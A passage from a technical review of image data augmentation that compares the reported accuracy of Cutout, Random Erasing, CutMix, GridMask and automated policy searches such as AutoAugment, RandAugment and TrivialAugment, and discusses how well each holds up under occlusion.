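Erasing scattered pixels instead of a rectangle increases the error. Zhong and colleagues gave random values to individual pixels, again in half of the images. Changing 1% of the pixels raised the error from 5.17% to 5.38%, and changing 40% raised it to 6.52%. They treated 40% as the fair comparison with Random Erasing, but that is the largest area a rectangle may cover. Even at 10% or 20%, which are closer to the average rectangle, the error was above 6%.

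Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so a network can recover an isolated missing pixel from those around it. Training on images with isolated pixels removed mainly teaches the network to tolerate speckle, which clean test photographs do not contain. When a whole region is missing, the network has to classify the object from its other parts or from the background.

Dropout acts inside the network, and in most forms of it, a feature removed from one feature map may remain in another. Cutout removes pixels from the input image, so they are missing from every later layer. DeVries and Taylor therefore considered Cutout closer to data augmentation than to dropout.

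Cropping removes pixels too, but only from the edges, and what remains is always one unbroken view. Random Erasing can take out the middle of an object and leave its outline. The two methods work well together, as Zhong and colleagues showed by training the same network with every combination of flips, crops and erasing:

| Augmentation | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 11.31% |
| Erasing | 10.13% |
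| Flips | 8.30% |
| Crops | 6.33% |
| Flips and crops | 5.17% |
| Flips, crops and erasing | 4.31% |

Used alone, Random Erasing helped less than flips or crops. Adding it to both still removed about a sixth of the remaining errors, so it is best used in addition to them.

### Accuracy on ordinary test images

The following results all include flips and crops, with and without the erasing method. They are averages over five training runs.

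| Method | Network | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | ResNet-18 | 4.72% → 3.99% | 22.46% → 21.96% |
| Cutout | WideResNet-28-10 | 3.87% → 3.08% | 18.80% → 18.41% |
| Random Erasing | PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.17% → 4.31% | 24.50% → 24.03% |
| Random Erasing | WideResNet-28-10 | 3.80% → 3.08% | 18.49% → 17.73% |

Both methods removed 15–20% of the errors on CIFAR-10 but only 2–4% on CIFAR-100. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, MixUp removed about 10% and 18% of the CIFAR-100 errors on similar networks. Erasing therefore seems less useful when there are many similar classes.

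The best size of square also depends on the dataset. As DeVries and Taylor enlarged the square, validation accuracy rose to a peak and then dropped, eventually below the accuracy without Cutout. The peak was at 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 and at 8 pixels on CIFAR-100, where the square hides only about 5% of the image on average. They attribute the smaller size to the finer distinctions among CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees, for example, are separate classes. A tree's surroundings are little help in telling which of the five it is, and the square can easily cover the small details that distinguish them.

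That explanation is reasonable but untested, because the two datasets also differ in the number of training images per class, which is 5,000 in CIFAR-10 and 500 in CIFAR-100. A network with fewer examples of each class might tolerate less erasing, regardless of how similar the classes are. On SVHN, which has ten digit classes and about 604,000 training images, the best square was even larger, at 20 pixels, and Cutout reduced the error from 1.60% to 1.30%.

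Erasing part of an image is meant to make a network use more of the object. DeVries and Taylor compared activations in networks trained with and without Cutout. With Cutout, activations were generally stronger in the early layers, and more of them were large in the deeper layers. They took this as a sign that the network was using a wider variety of features, though stronger activations are only indirect evidence of that.

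Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) used a more direct test, localization, in *CutMix*. They trained classifiers on class labels alone, then drew a box around the region of each test image that contributed most to the predicted class. A prediction counted as correct if the class was right and the box overlapped sufficiently with the true one. On photographs of 200 bird species, Cutout raised the score of a ResNet-50 from 49.4% to 52.8%, while with MixUp it was 49.3%. This suggests that a network trained with Cutout does respond to more of the bird. On ImageNet, however, Cutout raised the score only from 46.3% to 46.7%.

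None of these tests covers the objects in the test images, so they cannot confirm that erasing helps with occlusion.

### When the evidence is gone but the label stays

Cutout and Random Erasing remove a region of the image regardless of what it contains. The label "dog" is still right if the region covers only the dog's tail, but if it covers all of a small dog, the network is trained to label a picture of a lawn as "dog". In the terms of Chapelle and colleagues, the neighbourhood of the training example then includes images for which its label is wrong.

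Such an example can still be useful. Boats are usually on water, so a network that learns to guess "boat" from the water will do better on other photographs from the same source. DeVries and Taylor wanted networks to use context in this way, but relying on the background hurts accuracy if the backgrounds change.

An image of a digit has almost no context that helps identify it. An 8 with its left side covered may look like a 3. If both digits are equally likely, the best prediction is 0.5 for each, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.69. But the label still assigns a probability of 1 to "8", so the network can lower its training loss further only by memorizing which photograph the fragment came from.

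The clearest failure of Cutout is on exactly this kind of image. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, trained two networks on several datasets and on small random samples of them, and compared the test errors with and without Cutout:

| Training data | WideResNet-28-10 | Shake-Shake |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 3.9% → 3.1% | 2.9% → 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 images | 18.8% → 16.5% | 17.1% → 13.4% |
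| SVHN, about 600,000 images | 1.5% → 1.3% | 1.4% → 1.2% |
| SVHN, 1,000 images | 13.2% → 32.5% | 12.3% → 24.2% |

On the small SVHN sample, Cutout roughly doubled the errors of one network and more than doubled those of the other. A shortage of data can't fully explain this, because Cutout helped on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. DeVries and Taylor also found that it reduced the error from 14.2% to 12.7% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs with 5,000 labelled training images. The fact that SVHN images show digits can't alone explain the result either, because Cutout helped on the full SVHN set.

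The combination probably causes the damage. SVHN photographs are centred on the digit, and a 20-pixel square covers the centre of the image in about 39% of draws. With about 100 photographs of each digit, the network sees few legible examples and can easily memorize individual fragments, whereas 600,000 photographs include enough legible digits for it to learn their shapes and make memorizing hard. The size of the square may have made matters worse. Cubuk and colleagues followed DeVries and Taylor in using 20 pixels on the full dataset, and a square tuned for 600,000 images could well be too large for 1,000.

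A test on CIFAR-100 also suggests that the labels matter. Yun and colleagues trained PyramidNet-200, a large network with an error of 16.45% under ordinary training. Neither Cutout alone (16.53%) nor label smoothing alone (16.73%) helped, but using both lowered the error to 15.61%. Smoothing may help the network benefit from the covered images because it no longer trains the network to be fully confident when much of the object is missing. But it softens every label by the same amount, whether the square covers the object or only background.

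### CutMix

Erasing has a second cost, which is that the blank pixels teach the network nothing. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, describe how researchers soon moved from erasing to methods that fill the hole with part of another image. CutMix is the best-known of these. It hides part of the first image as Cutout does and mixes the labels as MixUp does:

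$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B.$$

Here $M$ is a mask with a 0 for each pixel inside a rectangular box and a 1 for each pixel outside it, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The new image shows $x_B$ inside the box and $x_A$ everywhere else. For each minibatch, the software proceeds as follows:

1. Pair the images at random, as in MixUp.
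2. Draw $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Make a box of width $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and height $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so that its area is a share $1-\lambda$ of the image, and centre it on a random point.
4. Trim off whatever extends past the border.
5. Copy the contents of the box from the partner image into the same position.
6. Reset $\lambda$ to the exact share of the first image that is still visible, and mix the labels with it.

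If CutMix combines a 32 by 32 pixel dog photograph with a cat photograph and $\lambda = 0.75$, it pastes a 16 by 16 pixel box from the cat photograph. If the whole box fits, it covers a quarter of the image, and the label is 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. If the box is centred on a corner of the image, only 8 by 8 pixels remain after trimming, and the label becomes 0.94 dog and 0.06 cat. Across random values of $\lambda$ and box positions, the pasted piece covers about 32% of the image on average, compared with half if boxes were never trimmed.

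Yun and colleagues compared the methods on the same networks, with $\alpha = 1$ for MixUp:

| Training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 | CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.68% | 16.45% | 3.85% |
| Cutout | 22.93% | 16.53% | 3.10% |
| MixUp | 22.58% | 15.63% | 3.09% |
| CutMix | 21.40% | 14.47% | 2.88% |

CutMix had the lowest error in every column. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is small enough to be partly chance, but its lead on the other two datasets is more than a percentage point, which is too large for that. All the error rates are somewhat too low, because Yun and colleagues report each network's best result during training rather than its final result.

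The comparison with Cutout on CIFAR-100 is somewhat unfair to Cutout, because Yun and colleagues used a 16-pixel square when DeVries and Taylor had found 8 pixels best for that dataset. A smaller square might have improved Cutout's result modestly, but hardly by the two points that CutMix gained.

Most of the improvement depends on adjusting the label. Yun and colleagues measured a CIFAR-100 error of 15.89% when they kept only the label of the image that filled more of the picture, 15.17% when they weighted both labels equally, and 14.47% when they weighted them by area. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern for MixUp.

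However, area is only a rough guide to content. The box may contain only carpet from the cat photograph, but the label will still assign a quarter of the probability to "cat". Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *IPF-RDA* that a large box of this kind produces a label that is mostly wrong. CutMix can also cover the whole dog with carpet, leaving neither animal visible. It reduces the erased-evidence problem by lowering the first label's weight in proportion to the hidden area, but it doesn't account for where the objects are.

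### Choosing what to erase

One way to avoid erasing a whole object is to spread the hole out. GridMask, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *GridMask Data Augmentation*, removes a regular grid of separate squares. A number $r$ sets how much of the image survives. Each unit of the grid loses a square whose side is $1-r$ times the side of the unit, so the share of the image that remains is

$$k = 1 - (1-r)^2.$$

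The best value of $r$ was 0.6 on ImageNet, which hides 16% of the image, and 0.4 on CIFAR-10, which hides 36%. Like DeVries and Taylor, Chen and colleagues found that less erasing worked best on the dataset with more classes.

Chen and colleagues defined a failure as a mask that removes at least 99% of the object or leaves at least 99% of it visible. In a simulation of 100,000 images with objects of various sizes, GridMask failed less often than Cutout at every size of square. But it is odd to count an untouched object as a failure, because DeVries and Taylor found that largely visible images are essential. Chen and colleagues' own ImageNet training included many such images, since they raised the probability of applying GridMask gradually from 0 to 0.8, leaving at least a fifth of the images unmasked throughout.

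With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, GridMask reduced the error from 23.5% to 22.1%, compared with 22.9% for Cutout. The Cutout result came from Yun and colleagues' experiments, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with every method themselves, and the errors were 4.72% without erasing, 3.75% with Cutout and 3.46% with GridMask. Random Erasing barely helped, with an error of 4.68%, although Zhong and colleagues had reported a reduction of 0.86 points on a similar network. Results for these methods evidently vary considerably between implementations, so a difference of 0.3 points between two of them is weak evidence that one is better.

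IPF-RDA tries to identify the parts of an image that matter for classification and protect them. Before the main training, it searches each image for pixels where tiny changes would make a classifier err, as in an adversarial attack, and scores their importance. In each epoch, it preserves a randomly chosen rectangle containing some of these pixels and lets the augmentation alter the rest. For CutMix, it pastes over a less important region and sets the label weights by importance instead of area. Yang and colleagues report consistent gains when they add this protection to Cutout, Random Erasing, GridMask and CutMix.

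The extra search needs a trained classifier and a pass over the whole training set, whereas Cutout adds almost no computation. IPF-RDA also keeps the most informative features visible, which conflicts with Cutout's original purpose: DeVries and Taylor first tried to hide such features so that the network would learn to manage without them. Protecting them makes the labels more reliable, but it may also give the network less practice with objects whose most recognizable part is hidden.

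## AutoAugment: searching for an augmentation policy

The best square size for Cutout depends on the dataset, so users have to tune it. A mixture of rotations, colour changes and erasing has dozens of such settings, far too many to try by hand, so AutoAugment automates the trials. Cubuk and colleagues adapted it from a technique for designing network architectures, in which one neural network generates a design, and the accuracy of a second network, built to that design and trained, guides the next one.

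### The search space

AutoAugment chooses among 16 operations. Five geometric operations shear (slant) the image horizontally or vertically, shift it horizontally or vertically, or rotate it. Nine change colour, contrast or sharpness. Of these, Invert produces a photographic negative, Solarize inverts only pixels above a brightness threshold, Equalize spreads the brightness values evenly over the available range, and Posterize reduces the number of distinct shades. The last two are Cutout and SamplePairing, which blends in a second image as MixUp does but keeps the first image's label.

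Each operation has one of 10 strengths and one of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Two operations in a fixed order make a sub-policy, and five sub-policies make a policy. The number of possible policies is therefore about

$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{2 \times 5} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}.$$

This total includes duplicates, because Invert has no strength setting and the order of the five sub-policies doesn't matter. Even without these duplicates, there are too many policies for anyone to try more than a tiny fraction.

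One sub-policy for SVHN, the house-number photographs, applies a horizontal shear with probability 0.9 and then Invert with probability 0.8. The two draws are independent, so an image can come out in four ways:

| Result | Calculation | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted and inverted | 0.9 × 0.8 | 72% |
| Slanted only | 0.9 × 0.2 | 18% |
| Inverted only | 0.1 × 0.8 | 8% |
| Unchanged | 0.1 × 0.2 | 2% |

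The shear has a strength of 7 out of 10, which moves the top row of a 32-pixel image about 7 pixels sideways relative to the bottom row. Each time the training software loads an image, it picks a sub-policy at random, so the same house number looks different from one epoch to the next. In Chapelle and colleagues' terms, a policy defines the neighbourhood around each training example, and AutoAugment searches for a good neighbourhood.

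### The search loop

The search repeats four steps:

1. A small recurrent network, the controller, makes 30 choices in sequence: the type, probability and strength of each of the ten operations. Each choice is a random draw, and the result is an input to the next one.
2. Another network, the child model, trains from scratch on images that the proposed policy has altered.
3. The software measures the child model's accuracy on validation images that were not part of its training data. This accuracy is the reward.
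4. The controller's weights change so that the choices behind a good reward become more likely.

Step 4 cannot use ordinary gradient descent, because accuracy is not a differentiable function of the controller's choices. Cubuk and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. In its simplest form, the controller's weights $\phi$ move in the direction

$$(R - b) \sum_{t=1}^{30} \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

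where $a_t$ is the choice at position $t$, $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. If recent child models averaged 80% and the new one reaches 82%, all 30 choices become a little more likely. If it reaches only 78%, they all become less likely. The version in AutoAugment, proximal policy optimization, also keeps each update small. (The "policy" in that name is the controller's own way of choosing, not the augmentation policy.)

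A single reward covers all 30 choices, so one trial reveals little about which ones helped. This is presumably one reason the search needs so many trials, with the controller proposing about 15,000 policies for each dataset. AutoAugment then combines the best five into a final policy with 25 sub-policies.

Joining policies adds variety. When Cubuk and colleagues trained networks on random selections from a pool of 500 good sub-policies, accuracy rose with the number selected, up to about 20. Child models train too briefly to benefit from that many. Even with five sub-policies, they needed more than 80 to 100 epochs to get the full effect, so Cubuk and colleagues trained each one for 120.

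To make 15,000 training runs practical, AutoAugment's search used a small network and little data. The child model for CIFAR-10 trained on 4,000 images instead of 50,000, the one for SVHN on 1,000, and the one for ImageNet on 6,000 images from 120 of the 1,000 classes. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) notes that this shortcut assumes the small task shares the core features of the large one; otherwise, the policy will not be the best one for the full dataset.

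### Cost and accuracy

Even with these shortcuts, the search took about 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for SVHN and 15,000 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 search would take seven months on a single GPU, or roughly 20 minutes per policy. *Population Based Augmentation* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2019) estimates the cost of that search at about $7,500, assuming $1.50 per GPU hour.

Test error fell on every dataset. In the table below, the first results column is for training with neither Cutout nor AutoAugment, and the last is for training with both. The exception is the small SVHN sample, where Cubuk and colleagues left out the fixed Cutout square because it hurt results.

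| Training data | Network | Neither | Cutout | AutoAugment and Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 images | WideResNet-28-10 | 18.8% | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 18.8% | 18.4% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet | 14.0% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| SVHN | WideResNet-28-10 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
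| SVHN, 1,000 images | WideResNet-28-10 | 13.2% | 32.5% | 8.2% |

With AutoAugment, the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 76.3% to 77.6%, and that of AmoebaNet-C, a much larger network, from 83.1% to 83.5%. The ResNet-50 gain may be overstated, because Cubuk and colleagues took the 76.3% from an earlier paper. In *TrivialAugment*, Müller and Hutter (2021) trained the same network for the same 270 epochs without a learned policy and reached 77.2% ± 0.3. AutoAugment's result is only 0.4 points above that baseline, though the two setups also differed in other ways, such as image and batch size.

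A policy can also help on datasets that were not used in the search. The CIFAR-100 results above used the policy found on CIFAR-10. Cubuk and colleagues also applied the ImageNet policy to five small datasets of larger photographs, training each network from scratch. The error fell from 6.7% to 4.6% on flowers, from 13.5% to 11.0% on pets, from 9.1% to 7.3% on aircraft, from 6.4% to 5.2% on cars and from 19.4% to 13.1% on Caltech-101, a set of assorted objects.

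A policy tuned to ImageNet also works well on flowers and aircraft, so most people can download a policy instead of spending compute on a search. This transfer suggests that much of the benefit is generic and that the exact settings may not matter very much. But the CIFAR-10 policy improved SVHN results only slightly, and less than SVHN's own policy did, so the settings do matter somewhat.

### What the policies contain

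The policies for CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ considerably. On CIFAR-10, the search favoured colour operations such as Equalize, AutoContrast, Color and Brightness. Only two of the 25 sub-policies include a shear, and three include Invert, with a probability of at most 10%. On SVHN, 14 of the 25 include a shear and 12 include Invert. The ImageNet policy resembles the CIFAR-10 one but often uses rotation.

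The contrast makes sense because a house number reads the same in white on black as in black on white, and many house numbers are slanted in the original photographs. A frog in negative colours, however, looks unlike any frog in the test set.

Such explanations deserve some caution. When Ho and colleagues ran their own search method on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same operations, Invert was very common in the resulting policy, and their best network's test error was 1.46%, almost identical to AutoAugment's 1.48%. AutoAugment's final policies also contain steps that add nothing. Five of the 25 ImageNet sub-policies are exact duplicates of others, and one CIFAR-10 sub-policy includes an Invert step with probability zero, so it is never applied.

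None of the three published policies contains Cutout, although the search could have chosen it. This is not surprising on CIFAR-10, where every image receives a fixed Cutout square after the policy, so a second square would probably add little. On ImageNet, no Cutout is applied after the policy, so the training images have no erased regions except the empty corners left by rotation and shearing. Any improvement on partly hidden objects would therefore need another explanation.

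### How much the search adds

Cubuk and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the CIFAR-10 policy with random choices and training WideResNet-28-10 with the resulting policies. They used 20 random versions in each case.

| Policy | Test error |
|---|---|
| As found by the search | 2.6% |
| Same operations, random probabilities and strengths | 3.0% |
| Everything random | 3.1% |

The AutoAugment paper concludes that random policies improve appreciably on the 3.9% baseline error and that the search improves on it further. However, its procedure applies Cutout last, which alone gives 3.1%. If the random-policy runs also applied Cutout, as the shared training procedure implies, the random operations contributed nothing and the search accounts for the whole half-point gain over Cutout alone.

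This would be a strong argument for searching, but it does not show that reinforcement learning is the right way to search. Cubuk and colleagues said they chose it for convenience and that evolutionary methods or a refined random search could work just as well. They considered the search space their main contribution. Later researchers first looked for ways to search it with less computation, then asked whether a search was necessary.

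### Cheaper searches

Most of AutoAugment's computation goes into training a new network for every candidate policy. Population Based Augmentation (PBA), by Ho and colleagues, avoids this by changing the policy while the networks train. Sixteen networks train side by side, each with its own augmentation probabilities and strengths, all starting at zero. Every three epochs, PBA replaces the weights and settings of each network in the bottom quarter by validation accuracy with those of a network in the top quarter, then randomly changes the copied settings. The whole search takes 3,200 epochs of training, compared with about 1.8 million for AutoAugment.

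PBA produces a schedule, with weak augmentation early in training and strong augmentation later. Ho and colleagues argued that the schedule itself improves accuracy, because a network can learn from easy images before it sees heavily altered ones. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the full schedule gave an error of 2.58%, compared with 2.66% when the order of the policies was shuffled, 2.76% when the final policy was used throughout, and 3.08% with Cutout alone. Ho and colleagues ran each of these PBA variants only once, so the evidence that the order matters is weak.

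Fast AutoAugment, from Lim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fast AutoAugment*, removes repeated training altogether. It splits the training data in two and trains a network on one part, $D_M$. It then freezes the network's weights $\theta^*$, applies candidate policies $\mathcal{T}$ to the other part, $D_A$, and looks for the policies under which the network still classifies best:

$$\mathcal{T}_* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{T}}\; \mathrm{acc}\big(\theta^* \mid \mathcal{T}(D_A)\big).$$

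If a network can still recognize a rotated frog, rotation probably keeps the label correct. Bayesian optimization guides the search by using the scores of earlier candidate policies to pick promising new ones. Scoring each one takes only a round of predictions.

| Search | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 5,000 GPU hours | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| PBA | 5 | 1 | not tried |
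| Fast AutoAugment | 3.5 | 1.5 | 450 |

The three groups used different graphics processors, so the ratios are approximate, but a thousandfold saving on CIFAR-10 would still be large after correcting for the hardware. Accuracy hardly fell. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, all three methods had errors between 2.6% and 2.7%. Fast AutoAugment was clearly worse in one case, PyramidNet on CIFAR-100, where its error was 11.7% compared with 10.7% for AutoAugment. Lim and colleagues suspected that they had searched too little or overtrained the network that scores the policies.

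Fast AutoAugment favours images that a trained network already classifies accurately. Adversarial AutoAugment, which Müller and Hutter describe, instead rewards the policies that produce the lowest accuracy on the training images. Both approaches work well, which is hard to explain if success depends on finding a particular best policy.

### Replacing the search with random choices

RandAugment reduces the search to two numbers, $N$ and $M$. For each image, it picks $N$ operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at strength $M$. In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) found good values by trying a few combinations on the full dataset with the network they intended to use.

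The RandAugment paper criticizes the original search for using a small task, because the best augmentation strength depends on the size of the network and of the training set. On CIFAR-10, wider WideResNets needed stronger augmentation, as one would expect from a regularizer. Larger training sets did too, which is more surprising, since small datasets usually need more regularization. The paper suggests that heavy distortion leaves too little usable signal when there are few images. Whatever the reason, a search with a small network and 4,000 images will tend to settle on augmentation that is too weak for the full task. The AutoAugment paper, by the same group, had reported that the policies did not seem sensitive to the number of images.

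The ImageNet results fit this account. ResNet-50 reached 77.6% accuracy with either RandAugment or AutoAugment. The much larger EfficientNet-B7 improved from 84.0% to 84.4% with AutoAugment and to 85.0% with RandAugment. On small datasets, AutoAugment did better. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the setting used for AutoAugment's search, WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.7% with AutoAugment and 86.8% with RandAugment. Searching appears to help when it can use the real task, which is practical only when that task is small.

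The RandAugment experiments also cast doubt on the colour operations. Adding rotation to a random set of operations raised CIFAR-10 validation accuracy by 1.3 points on average, and adding a shear raised it by 0.9. Contrast, colour and brightness made no difference, and Posterize lowered accuracy by 0.3. AutoAugment's search on the same dataset had selected colour operations more often than geometric ones. The results probably differ because the networks in these RandAugment experiments trained without flips or crops, so rotation and shearing supplied geometric variety that AutoAugment's networks already had.

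TrivialAugment has nothing to tune. For each image, it picks one operation at random, picks a strength at random from 0 to 30, and applies it. Müller and Hutter compared it with other methods in a single codebase, using the published policies for AutoAugment and Fast AutoAugment. They also included UniformAugment, an earlier method that picks two random operations at random strengths and skips each with probability 0.5. All the CIFAR runs applied a 16-pixel Cutout square after the other augmentations. The table gives test errors for WideResNet-28-10 and Müller and Hutter's estimates of the compute each search needs, as a multiple of one ordinary training run.

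| Method | Search cost | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further augmentation | none | 2.97% | 17.78% |
| AutoAugment | 40–800 | 2.69% | 17.09% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 1 | 2.57% | 16.73% |
| RandAugment | 4–80 | 2.88% | 16.90% |
| UniformAugment | none | 2.54% | 16.92% |
| TrivialAugment, RandAugment's strengths | none | 2.54% | 16.46% |
| TrivialAugment, wider strengths | none | 2.54% | 15.67% |

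On CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment's lead over AutoAugment is smaller than the uncertainty in AutoAugment's result, which is about 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100 its lead is larger, but more than half of it comes from a wider range of strengths that the other methods did not have, with rotations of up to 135 degrees instead of 30. Müller and Hutter also could not reproduce RandAugment's published results, so its row may understate its accuracy. But in a separate test with a smaller network, they tried all 90 combinations of RandAugment's $N$ and $M$ and still got a slightly higher error than with TrivialAugment (3.58% against 3.38%).

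These results are hard to reconcile with the 3.1% that Cubuk and colleagues reported for random policies. UniformAugment is nearly the same as a random AutoAugment policy. It differs mainly in drawing new operations for every image, whereas a random policy keeps its initial draws for the whole training run. The extra variety might explain the better result, although Cubuk and colleagues saw little benefit from using more than about 20 good sub-policies. Differences between the two codebases could also explain it. The comparison within one codebase is the better guide to practice, and in that comparison the searched policy did no better than random choice.

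Choosing operations at random still requires a good list to choose from, and people wrote that list. When Müller and Hutter added blurring, smoothing and flips, including upside-down ones, to AutoAugment's list, TrivialAugment's error rose from 2.53% to 2.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.96% to 2.37% on the core SVHN training set. Removing operations did less harm in RandAugment, where a smaller network trained with only 10 of the 14 operations, chosen at random, performed almost as well as with all 14.

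### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to adapt the augmentation without a separate search. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) scores the complexity of each training image and adjusts the augmentation accordingly. Its accuracy with ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 78.31%, compared with 78.07% for TrivialAugment in Müller and Hutter's experiments. Their margin of error was 0.27 points and the training setups may differ, so this is at most a small improvement. The paper describes its result as narrowing the gap between search-free and search-based methods, which implies that searching still works better in some settings, though Müller and Hutter would dispute that.

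*Ctrl-A* (2026) adapts the augmentation during training, using feedback from the network. PBA also varied augmentation over time, but it used a schedule found in advance on a group of smaller networks.

*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) points out that AutoAugment and its successors all choose from a fixed list of operations, and it proposes using a large language model to design new ones. Since random choice from the usual list performs so well, improving the list is probably more promising than improving the search.

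### What the reward leaves out

In symbols, AutoAugment looks for the policy $S$ that solves

$$\max_{S}\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{val}}\big(\theta^*(S)\big), \qquad \theta^*(S) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{S}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(S(x_i)), y_i\big).$$

The policy alters only the training images. The validation images are unaltered photographs from the same source, so the reward is accuracy on clean images. Suppose one policy gives 97.4% accuracy on clean images and 60% in fog, and another gives 97.3% and 75% (invented figures). The first policy earns the higher reward because the reward does not include robustness.

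Most of the later searches share this limitation, and some add to it by favouring images that resemble the originals. *FreeAugment* (2024) minimizes the loss on a validation split of the same dataset. *Faster AutoAugment* (2019) searches for policies that keep the distribution of augmented images close to that of the originals. *Deep AutoAugment* (2022) favours augmented images that would change the network's weights in the same direction as unaltered ones. Imitating fog would make images less like the originals, so the last two criteria would tend to penalize it.

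Robustness can still arise as a by-product. In the RandAugment paper, Cubuk and colleagues note that policies tuned for validation accuracy had also improved results on corrupted images. In the AutoAugment paper, they report an unusually small drop in accuracy on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set. *Greedy Policy Search* (2020) reports a similar effect for test-time augmentation, in which a network classifies several altered copies of a test image and averages its predictions. The paper calls it surprising that policies chosen on clean validation images also worked decently on corrupted ones and, in most cases, beat RandAugment at the strength that was best for clean images.

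Such by-products are hard to predict from the reward. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) offers a better predictor, the similarity between augmented and corrupted images. A search that selects contrast changes may therefore help with low-contrast test images but do little for blur.

A search could instead reward performance under shift directly if it had validation images that differ from the training images. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) creates such images by augmenting an ordinary validation set. The paper addresses the case where all the training data come from one source and the test data come from others. In a comparison of six existing approaches, choosing methods and settings by accuracy on the augmented validation images led to significantly better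 results on real new domains than choosing them by accuracy on unaltered images.

The paper's training method, which also uses crafted shifts, averaged 82.6% on four unfamiliar digit-image datasets, compared with 81.4% for the best earlier method tested and 52.0% for ordinary training. These figures reflect both training and validation, so they do not show how much the new validation set contributed.

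The paper uses the altered validation set to choose between methods and tune their settings, a much smaller task than searching AutoAugment's space. In principle the same change would work in AutoAugment, because the controller needs only a number as its reward. It would be difficult, though, to choose alterations that represent the conditions in which the model will be used. If the policy and the validation images relied on the same operations, a policy could score well simply because it trained the model on the distortions used to test it. The paper uses separate augmentations for validation for this reason, but even those may not be enough. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions* found that several augmentation schemes designed for robustness did much worse on corruptions unlike those in the standard benchmarks.

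## Robustness to occlusion

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the picture with nothing in front of it. Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, call this photographer bias. Because of this bias, accuracy on unaltered test images is a poor guide to how well a network recognizes partly hidden objects. Researchers therefore cover part of each test image and count how many images the network still classifies correctly.

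### The original Random Erasing test

Zhong and colleagues covered half of each CIFAR-10 test image with a rectangle of random pixel values. Training an 18-layer network with Random Erasing reduced its error rate on these images from 75.04% to 56.36%.

That is an accuracy of 25.0% against 43.6%, where guessing would give 10%. On intact images the two networks were less than a point apart, at 94.8% and 95.7%, so overall accuracy can't explain the difference. Random Erasing clearly improved relative robustness on this test, since the network trained with it kept 46% of its clean accuracy and the other kept 26%.

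The test's weakness is that its rectangles had the same random filling and range of shapes as those in training. Only their size was new, since the training rectangles never covered more than 40% of an image.

To classify a half-covered frog, a network has to recognize the frog from its visible part and ignore the covering. Random Erasing trains both skills, but learning to ignore its speckled rectangles may be useless when a leaf covers the frog. A test that also uses speckled rectangles can't measure the two skills separately.

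### Hiding up to 90% of an image

In *MergeMix*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested MixUp and CutMix, neither of which trains on speckled rectangles. They trained DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, on ImageNet for 300 epochs and then hid between 10% and 90% of each test image. The figures in brackets in the table are the share of clean accuracy that each network kept.

| Hidden | Ordinary training | MixUp | CutMix |
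|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.46% | 78.74% | 80.16% |
| 50% | 67.94% (90.0%) | 71.85% (91.2%) | 72.92% (91.0%) |
| 80% | 51.65% (68.4%) | 51.45% (65.3%) | 55.95% (69.8%) |
| 90% | 34.08% (45.2%) | 33.08% (42.0%) | 39.69% (49.5%) |

CutMix was more accurate than ordinary training at every level of occlusion, but most of this advantage came from higher accuracy overall. Its lead was 4.7 points on intact images, 5.0 points with half of the image hidden and 4.3 points with 80% hidden. CutMix also kept a slightly larger share of its intact-image accuracy, by one point with 50% hidden and four points with 90% hidden.

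MixUp's lead over the ordinary network was 3.3 points on intact images and 3.9 with half the image hidden, but it shrank to 2.0 points at 70% and disappeared at 80%. At 90%, the MixUp network was one point worse. With 50,000 test images, the 0.2-point difference at 80% is not meaningful. The one-point difference at 90% is probably more than sampling noise, though another training run might change it. A plausible reason for the decline is that MixUp never makes the network classify an object from a fragment.

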